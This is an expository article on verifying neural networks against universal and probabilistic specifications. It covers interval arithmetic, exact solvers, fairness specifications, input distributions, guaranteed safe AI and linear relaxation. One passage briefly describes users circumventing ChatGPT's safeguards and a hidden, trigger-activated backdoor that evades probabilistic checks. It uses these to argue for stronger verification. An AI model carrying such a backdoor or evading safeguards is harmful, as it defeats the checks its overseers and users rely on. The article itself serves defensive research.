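# Verifying machine-learned models against probabilistic specifications: interval methods and exact solvers

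## What verifying a learned model means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or other system has a stated property. Testing compares a system's results with the expected ones only on chosen inputs, whereas verification covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody would think to try. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use it on parts of their hardware or software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks.

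Learned models don't fit the classical picture well. A training algorithm fits their parameters to data, instead of an engineer writing their behaviour line by line. Developers often hope only that the model will be right on most of the inputs it meets, and a specification of that kind is a statement about probability. Researchers disagree about which tools suit such specifications. In *Trustworthy AI* (2019), a talk to specialists in formal methods, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing took the view that methods that compute with continuous ranges of numbers suit learned models better than solvers that search exactly through logical cases.

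### The task and its three verdicts

Logicians write the task as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P". M is the object to verify, and P is the property, or specification, which states precisely what M's outputs must satisfy and for which inputs. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the example of a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to take turns. P might be "deadlock free", and a proof assures every user that the program will never reach a deadlock, the state in which each part waits for another. This specification is universal, meaning that it must hold for every input or run in a stated set.

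For a neural network, M is a function f that turns one list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) into another (a score for each possible label). Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the universal specification as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

which means that whenever the input lies in the set X, the output lies in the set Y. Robustness to small disturbances is the usual case. X then contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in any pixel, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. Since X has, in effect, infinitely many members, testing cannot exhaust it.

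The network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In most networks that researchers verify, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and the pieces meet where the input to some ReLU changes sign.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show most of what follows:

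f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, so X is the unit square. At most one of the two ReLUs can be positive at any point, and f is the distance between x1 and x2. It ranges from 0 on the diagonal, where the inputs are equal, to 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). The universal specification "the output is at most 0.5 for all inputs" is false because the output at (1, 0) is 1. The specification becomes true if the bound is raised to 1.

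A program that attempts such a task, called a verifier, either proves the specification, refutes it with a counterexample, or returns *unknown* because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse to decide. The scoring in the field's annual competition gives an idea of how much practitioners value each result. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and nothing for an unknown, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally did not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagreed, the organisers ran the network on the counterexample from the tool that claimed a violation, ignoring the output that tool had reported, and accepted the refutation only if the specification failed there. One run of the network is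 enough to check a counterexample to a universal specification, while checking a proof takes more computation.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a verifier *sound* if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and *complete* if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Liu and colleagues require only that a sound verifier's proofs be correct, and they count a false refutation as a failure of completeness. The difference matters for methods that approximate. Suppose a method correctly but loosely bounds the example network's output between 0 and 2, and must decide whether the output ever exceeds 1. If the method answers "violated" because the upper bound is more than 1, but the output never actually exceeds 1, the method is still sound by Liu and colleagues' definition.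 It is unsound by the definition of Boetius and colleagues, which requires it to answer "unknown" given only these bounds. This stricter definition is better when engineers intend to act on refutations as well as proofs.

### Exact solvers and interval arithmetic

An exact solver decides a problem by searching through cases. There are several sorts:

- A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true.
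- An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas whose building blocks may also be statements about numbers, such as x1 − x2 > 0.5.
- A MILP solver (for "mixed-integer linear programming") finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers.

To verify a network with an SMT solver, an engineer encodes the network together with the negation of the specification. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the specification holds. In the example, one case is that x1 is at least x2, so the output equals x1 − x2. The solver searches this case for a point of the square where the output exceeds 0.5 and finds one, such as (1, 0). A MILP solver instead maximises the output, using an encoding with one binary variable per ReLU to record which of its two cases applies.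 The maximum is 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the specification fails. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, at most four in this example, and this growth is a persistent concern with exact search.

A plain SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so it can be applied to an ordinary network only after someone has translated the network's real-number arithmetic into that form. Wing's slide gives SAT only as an example of "exact solver based approaches", so it is fairer to Wing, and more interesting, to read the claim as also covering the SMT and MILP solvers that people actually apply to networks.

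Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of numbers, and the resulting range always contains the true value. In the example, x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, so x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 each lie between −1 and 1. ReLU cuts off the negative part of each range, leaving 0 to 1, and adding the two gives an output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two ReLUs are never positive together. Interval arithmetic does not keep track of this dependence, so its range includes the impossible case where both equal 1.

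With an upper bound of 2, interval arithmetic can neither prove the true specification "at most 1" nor refute the false one, "at most 0.5". Boetius and colleagues class the method as incomplete for this reason. The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive and then bounds each part separately. Here, splitting the unit square into four equal squares lowers the upper bound to 1 on each, which proves "at most 1". Refuting "at most 0.5" takes smaller squares, until one of them lies wholly in the region where the output exceeds 0.5. Interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the inputs is a complete verifier, according to Boetius and colleagues, though stronger tools use tighter bounds and cleverer splits. Interval methods are thus closer to exact solvers than they first appear, because a bounding method that keeps splitting is also searching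 through cases.

### Wing's claim and its later history

Wing, then director of data science at Columbia University, gave the talk in Washington on 25 September 2019 at the *Formal Methods at Scale Workshop* (2019). Wing's slides write the task as E, M ⊨ P, where E is the environment in which M operates. Conventional verification often leaves E implicit. When E is explicit, it might be a model of the operating system around driver code. For a learned model, Wing took E to be the random process or distribution that generates the inputs.

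One slide then lists technical challenges. Modelling E takes as much work as building M, and properties such as fairness and robustness have their own ambiguity or randomness. In the last item, Wing wrote that because M, P and E are statistical in nature, AI verification is "more amenable to methods over continuous domains", such as interval analysis, than to approaches based on exact solvers, such as SAT.

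The slides give the statistical nature of the task as the reason intervals are superior, but they contain no argument for that conclusion and no experiment comparing the two kinds of method. Judging the reason requires evidence on how the methods scale. The next slide lists several needs, including interpreting verification failures to repair E, M or P. Wing put the word "counterexamples" there in quotation marks, presumably because it does not carry over to a statistical model without some adjustment.

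The 2020 paper changes the notation to D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for both the data available for training and testing and the unseen data on which the model will have to work. Wing suggested specifying a random process or a probability distribution for the unseen data, but noticed that this may be circular. If the assumptions behind D are the same ones used to build the model, the check is hardly independent. One solution Wing gave is to validate D separately with statistical tools.

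The paper is also more explicit about how P changes. A traditional property begins with "for all inputs". A learned model is meant to work only on the distributions that real-world phenomena produce, so Wing proposed that P should range over a suitable class of distributions, but left open how to specify that class. Wing also asked, without answering, what the equivalent of a counterexample would be and how engineers should use it. Wing called more broadly for techniques that can handle real numbers, nonlinear functions and probability distributions, and the preference for intervals over SAT does not reappear.

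Wing (2021), the version in *Communications of the ACM*, keeps this framing and adds a passage on related work. It mentions ReluVal and Neurify, two verifiers that use interval analysis to reduce the number of cases they must explore while still giving strong guarantees. Suman Jana and Junfeng Yang, who helped create both tools, were Wing's colleagues at Columbia, and Wing thanks Jana in the article for insights into what makes verifying AI systems different. This connection may explain the preference in the talk, though Wing never says so explicitly. The same passage cites FairSquare, a verifier for fairness properties, as an example of probabilistic verification. FairSquare depends on an exact solver. According to Boetius and colleagues, it divides the input space into boxes and refines the division by SMT solving.

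The same framing appears in attendees' notes on *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2025), a summer-school lecture given on 30 June 2025, six years after the talk. The task is again D, M ⊨ P, and ⊨ "could be interval analysis or probabilistic logics". SMT solvers appear only in the account of traditional verification. The 2025 statement is milder than the 2019 one because it recommends intervals without ranking them above other methods.

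An ordinary trained network has fixed real-valued weights, positive or negative, and always produces the same output for the same input, as in the two-ReLU example. When such a network returns scores, the randomness comes from its inputs. Wing's description of M as inherently probabilistic is therefore not right for these networks, and neither is the 2020 paper's description of the labels on a network's edges as probabilities. The parameters of a Bayesian neural network do follow a probability distribution, but Boetius and colleagues treat verifying these networks as a separate, higher-dimensional problem.

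### From every input to most inputs

Suppose the example network's inputs follow an input distribution D that is uniform on the unit square, so the probability of any region is its area. The output exceeds 0.5 in two triangles, one at the corner (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Each is a right triangle with legs of length 0.5, so its area is 0.125. The violation rate, which is the probability under D that an input breaks the required property, is therefore exactly 0.25, so the output is at most 0.5 with probability 0.75.

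One form of probabilistic specification requires the property to hold with at least a stated probability when inputs come from D. For this network, "at most 0.5 with probability at least 0.7" is true, but the same statement with 0.8 in place of 0.7 is false. The universal version is false because it fails at the point (1, 0). That point does not affect either probabilistic version, because any single point has probability zero under a uniform distribution.

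There are three approaches to establishing such a statement for a network too large to analyse geometrically by hand. Interval methods cover the input space with boxes, bound the output on each, and add up the probabilities of the boxes where the bounds are conclusive. Exact solvers work through the network's linear pieces and identify the violating region precisely. Sampling draws inputs from D, runs the network on each, and counts the violations. A thousand draws from the unit square would give about 250 violations.

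Wing's slide compares only the first two. In the later papers, Wing likens statistical approaches, such as sampling, to the testing and simulation that complement the verification of ordinary systems. Sampling requires only the ability to run the model, but its guarantee is weaker because an unlucky draw can mislead. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound", meaning that their proofs are valid only with a probability fixed in advance, and prefer bounds that are certain to hold for high-risk applications.

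## How specifications change when inputs come from a distribution

A verifier needs the required property as a formula that it can evaluate. Boetius and colleagues use a satisfaction function g, which takes an input and the network's output and returns a number. The number is zero or more if the output is acceptable and negative if it is not. For the property "the output is at most 0.5" in the two-ReLU example, g(x, f(x)) = 0.5 − f(x). The universal specification becomes

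g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in X

and the simplest probabilistic specification is

P[g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0] ≥ 1 − δ when x comes from D

Here δ is the highest violation rate the specification allows. The example network has a violation rate of 0.25, so it passes only if δ is at least 0.25.

A universal specification that holds on X also holds on every subset of X, but a probabilistic one may not, because violations can cluster. Half of the example's violating area lies in the lower-right quarter of the square, where x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is below it. Among inputs from that quarter, the violation rate is 0.5, twice the overall rate. Similarly, a model that makes decisions about people can have a low violation rate overall but a very high one for a particular town or age group.

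Combining probabilistic properties also weakens the guarantee. If two universal specifications each hold on a set, they also hold together on it. But if two properties each fail with probability at most δ, we can conclude only that both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The worst case is when the failures never coincide, as with the example's two violating triangles, whose areas add up. An engineer who wants a hundred properties to hold together with probability 0.99, and doesn't know how their failures overlap, has to prove that each holds with probability 0.9999.

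Proving that a property holds everywhere on a set that carries 99% of the probability shows that the violation rate is at most 1%, whatever happens outside the set. Even with δ = 0, a probabilistic specification can be weaker than a universal one, because it allows violations in regions of X where D assigns no probability. The two are equivalent for ReLU networks and continuous g if D has positive density on all of X. The network's output and g both change continuously, so a violation at one point implies violations in a small region around it, and that region has positive probability.

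### Demographic parity as a specification

Some requirements compare several probabilities. Boetius and colleagues cover these with a more general form:

F(p1, …, pv) ≥ 0, where pi = P[gi(xi, f(xi)) ≥ 0] and xi comes from Di

Each probability has its own property and may have its own input distribution. F combines the probabilities into one number. F and the functions gi may use linear functions, multiplication, division and monotone functions such as the minimum. The specification with a single probability is the case F(p) = p − (1 − δ).

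Their leading example is demographic parity, a fairness requirement for networks that answer yes or no about a person, as in hiring or lending. It compares the rates of yes answers in two groups:

P[yes | disadvantaged] / P[yes | advantaged] ≥ 0.8

The threshold of 0.8 is a common choice. The general form has no conditional probabilities, so Boetius and colleagues replace each of them with a quotient of two ordinary ones. Let a be an input that equals 1 for members of the historically advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and let the network return one score for yes and one for no. Four probabilities are then enough:

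| Probability | Event | Satisfaction function |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | disadvantaged, and the answer is yes | min(yes score − no score, −a) |
| p2 | disadvantaged | −a |
| p3 | advantaged, and the answer is yes | min(yes score − no score, a − 1) |
| p4 | advantaged | a − 1 |

The minimum works as an "and", because the smaller of two numbers is at least zero only if both are. The rate for the disadvantaged group is p1/p2 and the rate for the advantaged group is p3/p4, so the specification is

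F(p1, p2, p3, p4) = (p1 · p4)/(p2 · p3) − 0.8 ≥ 0

Suppose that 40% of applicants are disadvantaged, and that the network approves 30% of them and 40% of the others. Then p1 = 0.12, p2 = 0.4, p3 = 0.24 and p4 = 0.6. The ratio is 0.75, so the network fails. If it approved 35% of disadvantaged applicants, the ratio would be 0.875 and it would pass. The ratio is undefined if the network never approves an advantaged applicant, and Boetius and colleagues assume that such cases do not arise.

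Demographic parity is a property of the network and the input distribution D together, so no single applicant can violate it, and a change in D alone can break it. For example, a network that satisfies demographic parity in one city may fail, with the same weights, in another city where disadvantaged applicants have fewer years of schooling on record.

Fairness also has universal versions. Dependency fairness, for example, requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in the protected attribute, such as gender. Boetius and colleagues reject it as insufficient because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network. Other inputs may still be closely correlated with gender, so the approval rates may stay as far apart as before. In this case the probabilistic specification is more demanding, so a universal quantifier does not by itself make a requirement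 strict.

### Where the randomness sits

Only the input is random in these formulas, since a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. People often mistakenly call the weights probabilities, as Wing's 2020 paper does, perhaps because the last step of many classifiers rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are often called probabilities too, but the same image always produces the same ones. A score of 0.9 for "cat" does not mean that 90% of such images under D show cats, unless someone has checked the scores against labelled data.

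Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different functions. As Wing notes, a verifier may have to deal with code that a nondeterministic process produced. A proof about one trained network doesn't carry over to another trained the same way.

In a Bayesian neural network, where the weights w are random too, the order of the quantifiers starts to matter. One possible specification is

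P[g(x, f_w(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in X] ≥ 1 − δ when w is random

and a weaker one requires only that, for each x in X separately, the property holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the weights. Suppose that each draw of the weights fails on a different tenth of the inputs, so that every input is safe in nine draws out of ten. The weaker specification then holds with δ = 0.1. The stronger one fails completely, because every draw has inputs on which it breaks the property.

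In language models, the randomness is usually in the output. The network deterministically computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A separate sampling step then picks one piece at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A specification for the whole procedure might require that, for every prompt in a set, the probability of a harmful answer is at most δ. This gives limited protection against a user who repeats a prompt. If a harmful answer has probability 0.001, a user who submits the prompt a thousand times will get at least one with probability about 0.63.

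### Choosing the quantifier

The case for universal specifications is clearest when someone is trying to make the model fail, because an attacker does not sample from the distribution of inputs that arise in ordinary use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. Their extreme case is a model with a hidden backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary inputs, such a model can satisfy a probabilistic specification with a very small δ and still fail whenever the person who planted the backdoor wants it to.

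Small safety controllers also suit universal specifications. The ACAS Xu networks, a set of 45 networks for collision avoidance in crewless aircraft, take only five numbers as input, so engineers can say what the right advice is for whole regions of the input space and can reasonably demand that it be right throughout each region. Some of these networks still violate a safety property that researchers wrote for them. A probabilistic question is then a useful follow-up, and Boetius and colleagues compute the violation rate, which measures how much of the region is affected.

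Some error is unavoidable on many of the tasks that models learn. Boetius and colleagues use census data to train networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from inputs such as age, sex, education and weekly working hours. Two people can have identical inputs but incomes on different sides of $50,000, and a network will be wrong about one of them. The specification "correct for every person" is therefore false for every network. A specification that allows a certain error rate can at least distinguish good networks from bad ones.

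For other tasks, such as detecting pedestrians in images, nobody can write a formula that gives the correct output for every input. Researchers instead prove robustness near particular labelled photographs, which leaves all other images uncovered. Probabilistic specifications have the same difficulty, because g must still be a formula in the input and output. "The network is right with probability 0.99" needs a distribution over inputs together with their correct labels. Labelled test data supplies samples from such a distribution, so sampling is better suited to checking accuracy. Interval methods and exact solvers would also need a mathematical model of the labels. They are better suited to properties that can be computed from the input and output alone, such as demographic parity or a limit on a control signal.

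A specification can also combine the two quantifiers by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over x drawn from D, the property holds for every input within ε of x. For example, a photograph is drawn at random, and an attacker then alters it slightly. In the two-ReLU example, suppose the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.1, even if this takes the point outside the square. This can increase the distance between x1 and x2 by 0.2, so the attack succeeds wherever the original distance exceeds 0.3. Those points form two triangles with legs of 0.7 and a total area of 0.49, so the violation rate rises from 0.25 to 0.49. Wing suggests that meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening an image, would be more interesting to cover than arbitrary changes to pixels.

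Wing's proposal to quantify over distributions connects the universal and probabilistic forms. The specification becomes

P[g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0] ≥ 1 − δ for every D in a class of distributions

A specification can require that the probability of violating a property be at most δ under every input distribution D in a class. If the class contains a single distribution, this is the usual probabilistic specification. If it contains every distribution on X, it includes those that put all their probability on one point, so for any δ below 1 the specification is equivalent to the universal one, which requires the property to hold for every input in X. An attacker in effect chooses D, so much of the practical disagreement about quantifiers is about how large a class of distributions the model should withstand.

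### Specifying the whole system

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, whose work Wing cites on this point, write the specification for the whole system. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a network detects obstacles in camera images. It may not be possible to define "obstacle" formally, but it is easy to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object. Engineers can work back from this requirement to what the network must do in which situations. Misreading a tree may then be harmless if the tree is distant, but not if it is ten metres away.

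The right specification for a network depends on its job. In Wing's example, a vision model used on the road should recognise a car with a dented side as a car, while a model that inspects cars on an assembly line should react to the dent.

Treating inputs as draws from a distribution also changes what a violation rate means. A detector that errs on 1% of images does not cause a crash in 1% of encounters, because the car sees many images before it must brake. How much this repetition helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundant components. If each of two components fails with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². For n = 100, that is one in ten thousand, but if the same fog makes both components fail, the probability may still be one in a hundred.

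A system-level specification needs a model of everything around the network, including roads, weather and other drivers. Wing accepted the system-level view but also asked what can be proved about the learned component alone, and how such results "lift" to the system. A component-level specification replaces the model of the surroundings with an assumed distribution over the component's inputs, which also needs to be justified.

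### Where D comes from

For simple data, D may be a textbook distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and variance. Wing doubted that this would work for large real-world datasets, which may fit no common model or may need thousands of parameters. Separate statistical checks are one way to avoid the circularity between D and the model. Wing suggested a second, which is to start with a specification small enough for a person to inspect and then repeatedly refine D, M and P as verification exposes problems. Conventional verification has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the specifications of the environment and the property are correct.

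Boetius and colleagues follow the usual practice in their census example. They fit a Bayesian network to the same data used to train the classifiers, and use this network as D. A Bayesian network, which is unrelated to a Bayesian neural network, is a graph of variables, each with a probability table or formula that depends on its parents. If the survey missed a group of people, or the graph left out a link between sex and working hours, a proof of demographic parity would hold for the fitted D but might not hold for the population.

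The verification method also restricts which input distributions can be used. D. Boetius and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and need an exact formula for the probability of each box. Many discrete distributions have one, as do single continuous variables with a known cumulative distribution, and mixtures and Bayesian networks built from these. A normal distribution with correlated variables does not, so they start from independent normal variables and add a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them. For photographs, a neural network that generates images could be added in the same way, though the proof would then be about generated photographs.

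Sometimes D is only a convention. For one ACAS Xu property, Boetius and colleagues take D to be uniform over the input region, so the resulting error rate is the share of the region's volume in which the network errs. This rate can be used to rank networks, but it does not measure how often they would fail in flight, because real aircraft encounters are not uniformly distributed.

Dependence between inputs deserves particular care, because it is hard to estimate and can decide the result. Suppose we know that x1 and x2 in the two-ReLU example are each uniform between 0 and 1, but not how they are related:

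- If they are independent, the violation rate is 0.25, as before.
- If they are always equal, the output is always 0 and so is the violation rate.
- If x2 = 1 − x1, the violation rate is 0.5.
- Let x2 be x1 + 0.51 when x1 is below 0.49, x1 − 0.51 when x1 is above 0.51, and x1 itself in between. Both inputs are still uniform, and the violation rate is 0.98.

Perfect knowledge of each input separately therefore leaves the violation rate of this network almost entirely open.

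Even a good estimate of D can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver's intervention. That record is evidence of a low failure rate under the same conditions, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once the cars are familiar. The researchers advise developers to assume that the distribution will shift, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

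A proven bound on the violation rate can be extended to a new input distribution if the shift is limited. If no event's probability changes by more than τ, the violation rate rises by at most τ. This bound is loose for rare failures, since a proven rate of 0.001 and a τ of 0.05 guarantee only that the new rate is at most 0.051. Limiting the ratio between old and new probabilities can give a tighter bound. If no event becomes more than twice as likely, the rate at most doubles, to 0.002. Either limit is a further assumption about the world that needs evidence.

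### Sets of distributions in place of one

If more than one distribution D fits the evidence, a verifier can work with all of those that do. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) develop this idea for neural networks in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*. They describe each input by an interval belief structure, which is a list of ranges with lower and upper bounds on the probability of each. For instance, we might know that x1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of falling in the lower half of its range, and likewise for the upper half. At least one distribution fits such a list if the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

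Dependence between inputs needs separate treatment. A copula is a function that joins the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution, so it contains all the information about their dependence. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use an imprecise copula, a pair of lower and upper limits on the unknown copula. They carry it through the network layer by layer, together with the description of the individual inputs. At each linear step, they combine the input ranges by interval arithmetic and bound the probability of every combination. At each ReLU, they merge the ranges that may end up at zero. This gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe, which hold for every distribution compatible with the input information.

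For the two-ReLU network with uniform inputs and unknown dependence, any sound method must return the correct but uninformative range of 0 to 1 for the violation rate. An analyst who assumed independence would have reported 0.25 with unjustified confidence. The method has not yet been implemented. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the number of ranges also grows exponentially with each linear step. It uses intervals to bound not only the values in the network but also the probabilities in D, a role that Wing's 2019 slide did not mention.

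*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies sets of distributions to a complete control system. One test case is a simulated car that must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A vision network estimates the car's position from images, and a controller chooses the throttle from that estimate. The networks and the car's dynamics are deterministic, and the randomness comes from the environment in which the camera takes its images.

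Their method has three steps:

1. They divide positions and speeds into small cells. From recorded runs they count how often the vision network makes errors of each size in each cell, and convert the counts into confidence intervals. This gives an interval Markov decision process, a model of a system moving between states in which the transition probabilities are ranges. With confidence 1 − α, it contains the true system.
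2. A standard program for checking probabilistic models finds the worst case over all the distributions within the ranges. The system then meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.
3. They record new runs in the environment where the system will operate, and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the error probabilities there. The probability that these lie inside the old ranges is 1 − γ.

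With confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Here β bounds the probability that a run fails, and γ describes how far to trust the model that produced β. Wider ranges in the first step make a new environment more likely to fit, but they lower the guaranteed probability of safety. The third step partly addresses Wing's circularity problem by testing the assumed distributions on data not used to build them.

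The practical version is weaker than this. Each cell gets its own confidence, and Peper and colleagues report the median over all cells because cells with few observations would otherwise lower the figure. Up to half of the cells may therefore have lower confidence than the median, and the car may spend much of its time in them. Even the lowest cell's confidence would be too high, because the guarantee requires all cells to fit at once. In the two case studies, the median reliably separated familiar environments from shifted ones, so it can be used to detect a shift, but it is not the γ of the theorem.

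### A world model in the role of D

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Wing and Seshia, extend the scheme to AI systems that act in the world. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The input distribution D describes only what goes into a model, whereas a world model must also describe what follows from the outputs. A specification for a medical system, for example, needs a world model to cover how the system's prescriptions affect patients.

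Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the assumptions stay hidden in the training data. The middle levels run from opaque learned simulators, through causal models audited by human experts, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds, the most extreme form of universal quantification. Because human behaviour is hard to model both accurately and intelligibly, they recommend listing a set of possible behaviours and verifying the specification for each.

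Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse specific threats directly. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose onboard software engineers verified. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer.

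Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 0.999 if ε is one in a million, but only 0.37 if ε is one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because people might not be able to inspect or verify the model inside such an AI.

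*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. A model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a proof that relies only on this limit is valid if the temperature does stay below it. Monitors can compare the model with reality during operation and hand control to a simpler, safer system when they disagree. This is a good answer for machines with a few measurable quantities and a safe fallback. It is less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, where the relevant quantities are hard even to name. Very cautious models can also become useless. For example, if the model allows other drivers to do anything, a crash is always possible, so no controller can pass verification.

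The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course. According to the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*), its original aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA explained that it had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because it now expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop (ARIA, 2025). In 2026 ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the applied part of the programme, which had targeted physical systems, would focus mainly on cybersecurity. ARIA kept the core mission of building mathematical tools for assurance. Cybersecurity is an easier setting for the approach in one respect,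 because the behaviour of software can be described far more exactly than that of roads or patients.

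## The case for interval methods

Wing ranked interval methods above exact solvers without giving an argument, but one can be built from research published in the years around the talk. A network's inputs are real numbers, or close to it, and every layer is a continuous function, so a single calculation with ranges can cover infinitely many inputs, while a test covers one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so if an attacker could choose between just two values for each pixel, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to test.

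### Carrying ranges through a layer

A program that carries ranges through a network needs a rule for the affine layers, which multiply by weights and add constants, and a rule for the nonlinear functions between them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. For an affine layer with weight matrix W and constants b, the rule is

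new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The centre passes through the layer like any ordinary input. The signs drop out of the second line because each input may deviate in whichever direction moves the output furthest. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so for a range from l to u the new endpoints are simply ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same endpoint rule works for other increasing functions, such as the sigmoid.

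In the two-ReLU example, over the whole unit square, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so both first-layer differences have centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The remaining steps give the output range [0, 2], as before.

An ordinary run of a network takes one matrix multiplication per layer and this method takes two, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that it needs about as much computation as two ordinary runs. Graphics processors (GPUs) perform the same operations when a network classifies images, so a program can bound a large batch of boxes at once. The amount of computation does not depend on how many ReLUs could be either positive or zero, a number that determines how many cases an exact solver may have to search.

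Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bounds by merging the specification with the last layer. Suppose a network computes a hidden value h between 0 and 1, then scores "cat" as h + 0.1 and "dog" as h. The separate ranges for the scores, 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, overlap, so they cannot prove that "cat" always wins. If the program subtracts the "dog" formula from the "cat" formula before computing bounds, h cancels and the difference is always 0.1.

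### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information about shared inputs that interval arithmetic loses. It bounds each value in the network above and below by linear functions of earlier values. It is the basis of CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and of Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly.

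Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, and u is at most 0, the output is always 0. If l is at least 0, the output is always z. The ReLU is undecided if l is negative and u is positive. Its upper line then joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is 0 at z = l and u at z = u, and the graph lies on or below this line between those points. Both 0 and z are valid lower lines. Singh and colleagues choose the one that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line, which is 0 when u is at most −l and z otherwise. Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but the number of constraints could then grow very rapidly in later layers.

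To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works backwards from the output, which it writes as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the layer before, and the program repeats the step until only the inputs are left. The maximum of this function over the input box is its value at the centre plus, for each input, the radius times the absolute value of the coefficient. The method needs l and u for every hidden ReLU in advance. Interval arithmetic can provide them, but applying CROWN to the earlier layers first gives tighter values.

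In the two-ReLU example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs, so both upper lines are (z + 1)/2. Their sum is

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the upper bound is 1, the true maximum, instead of the 2 from interval arithmetic.

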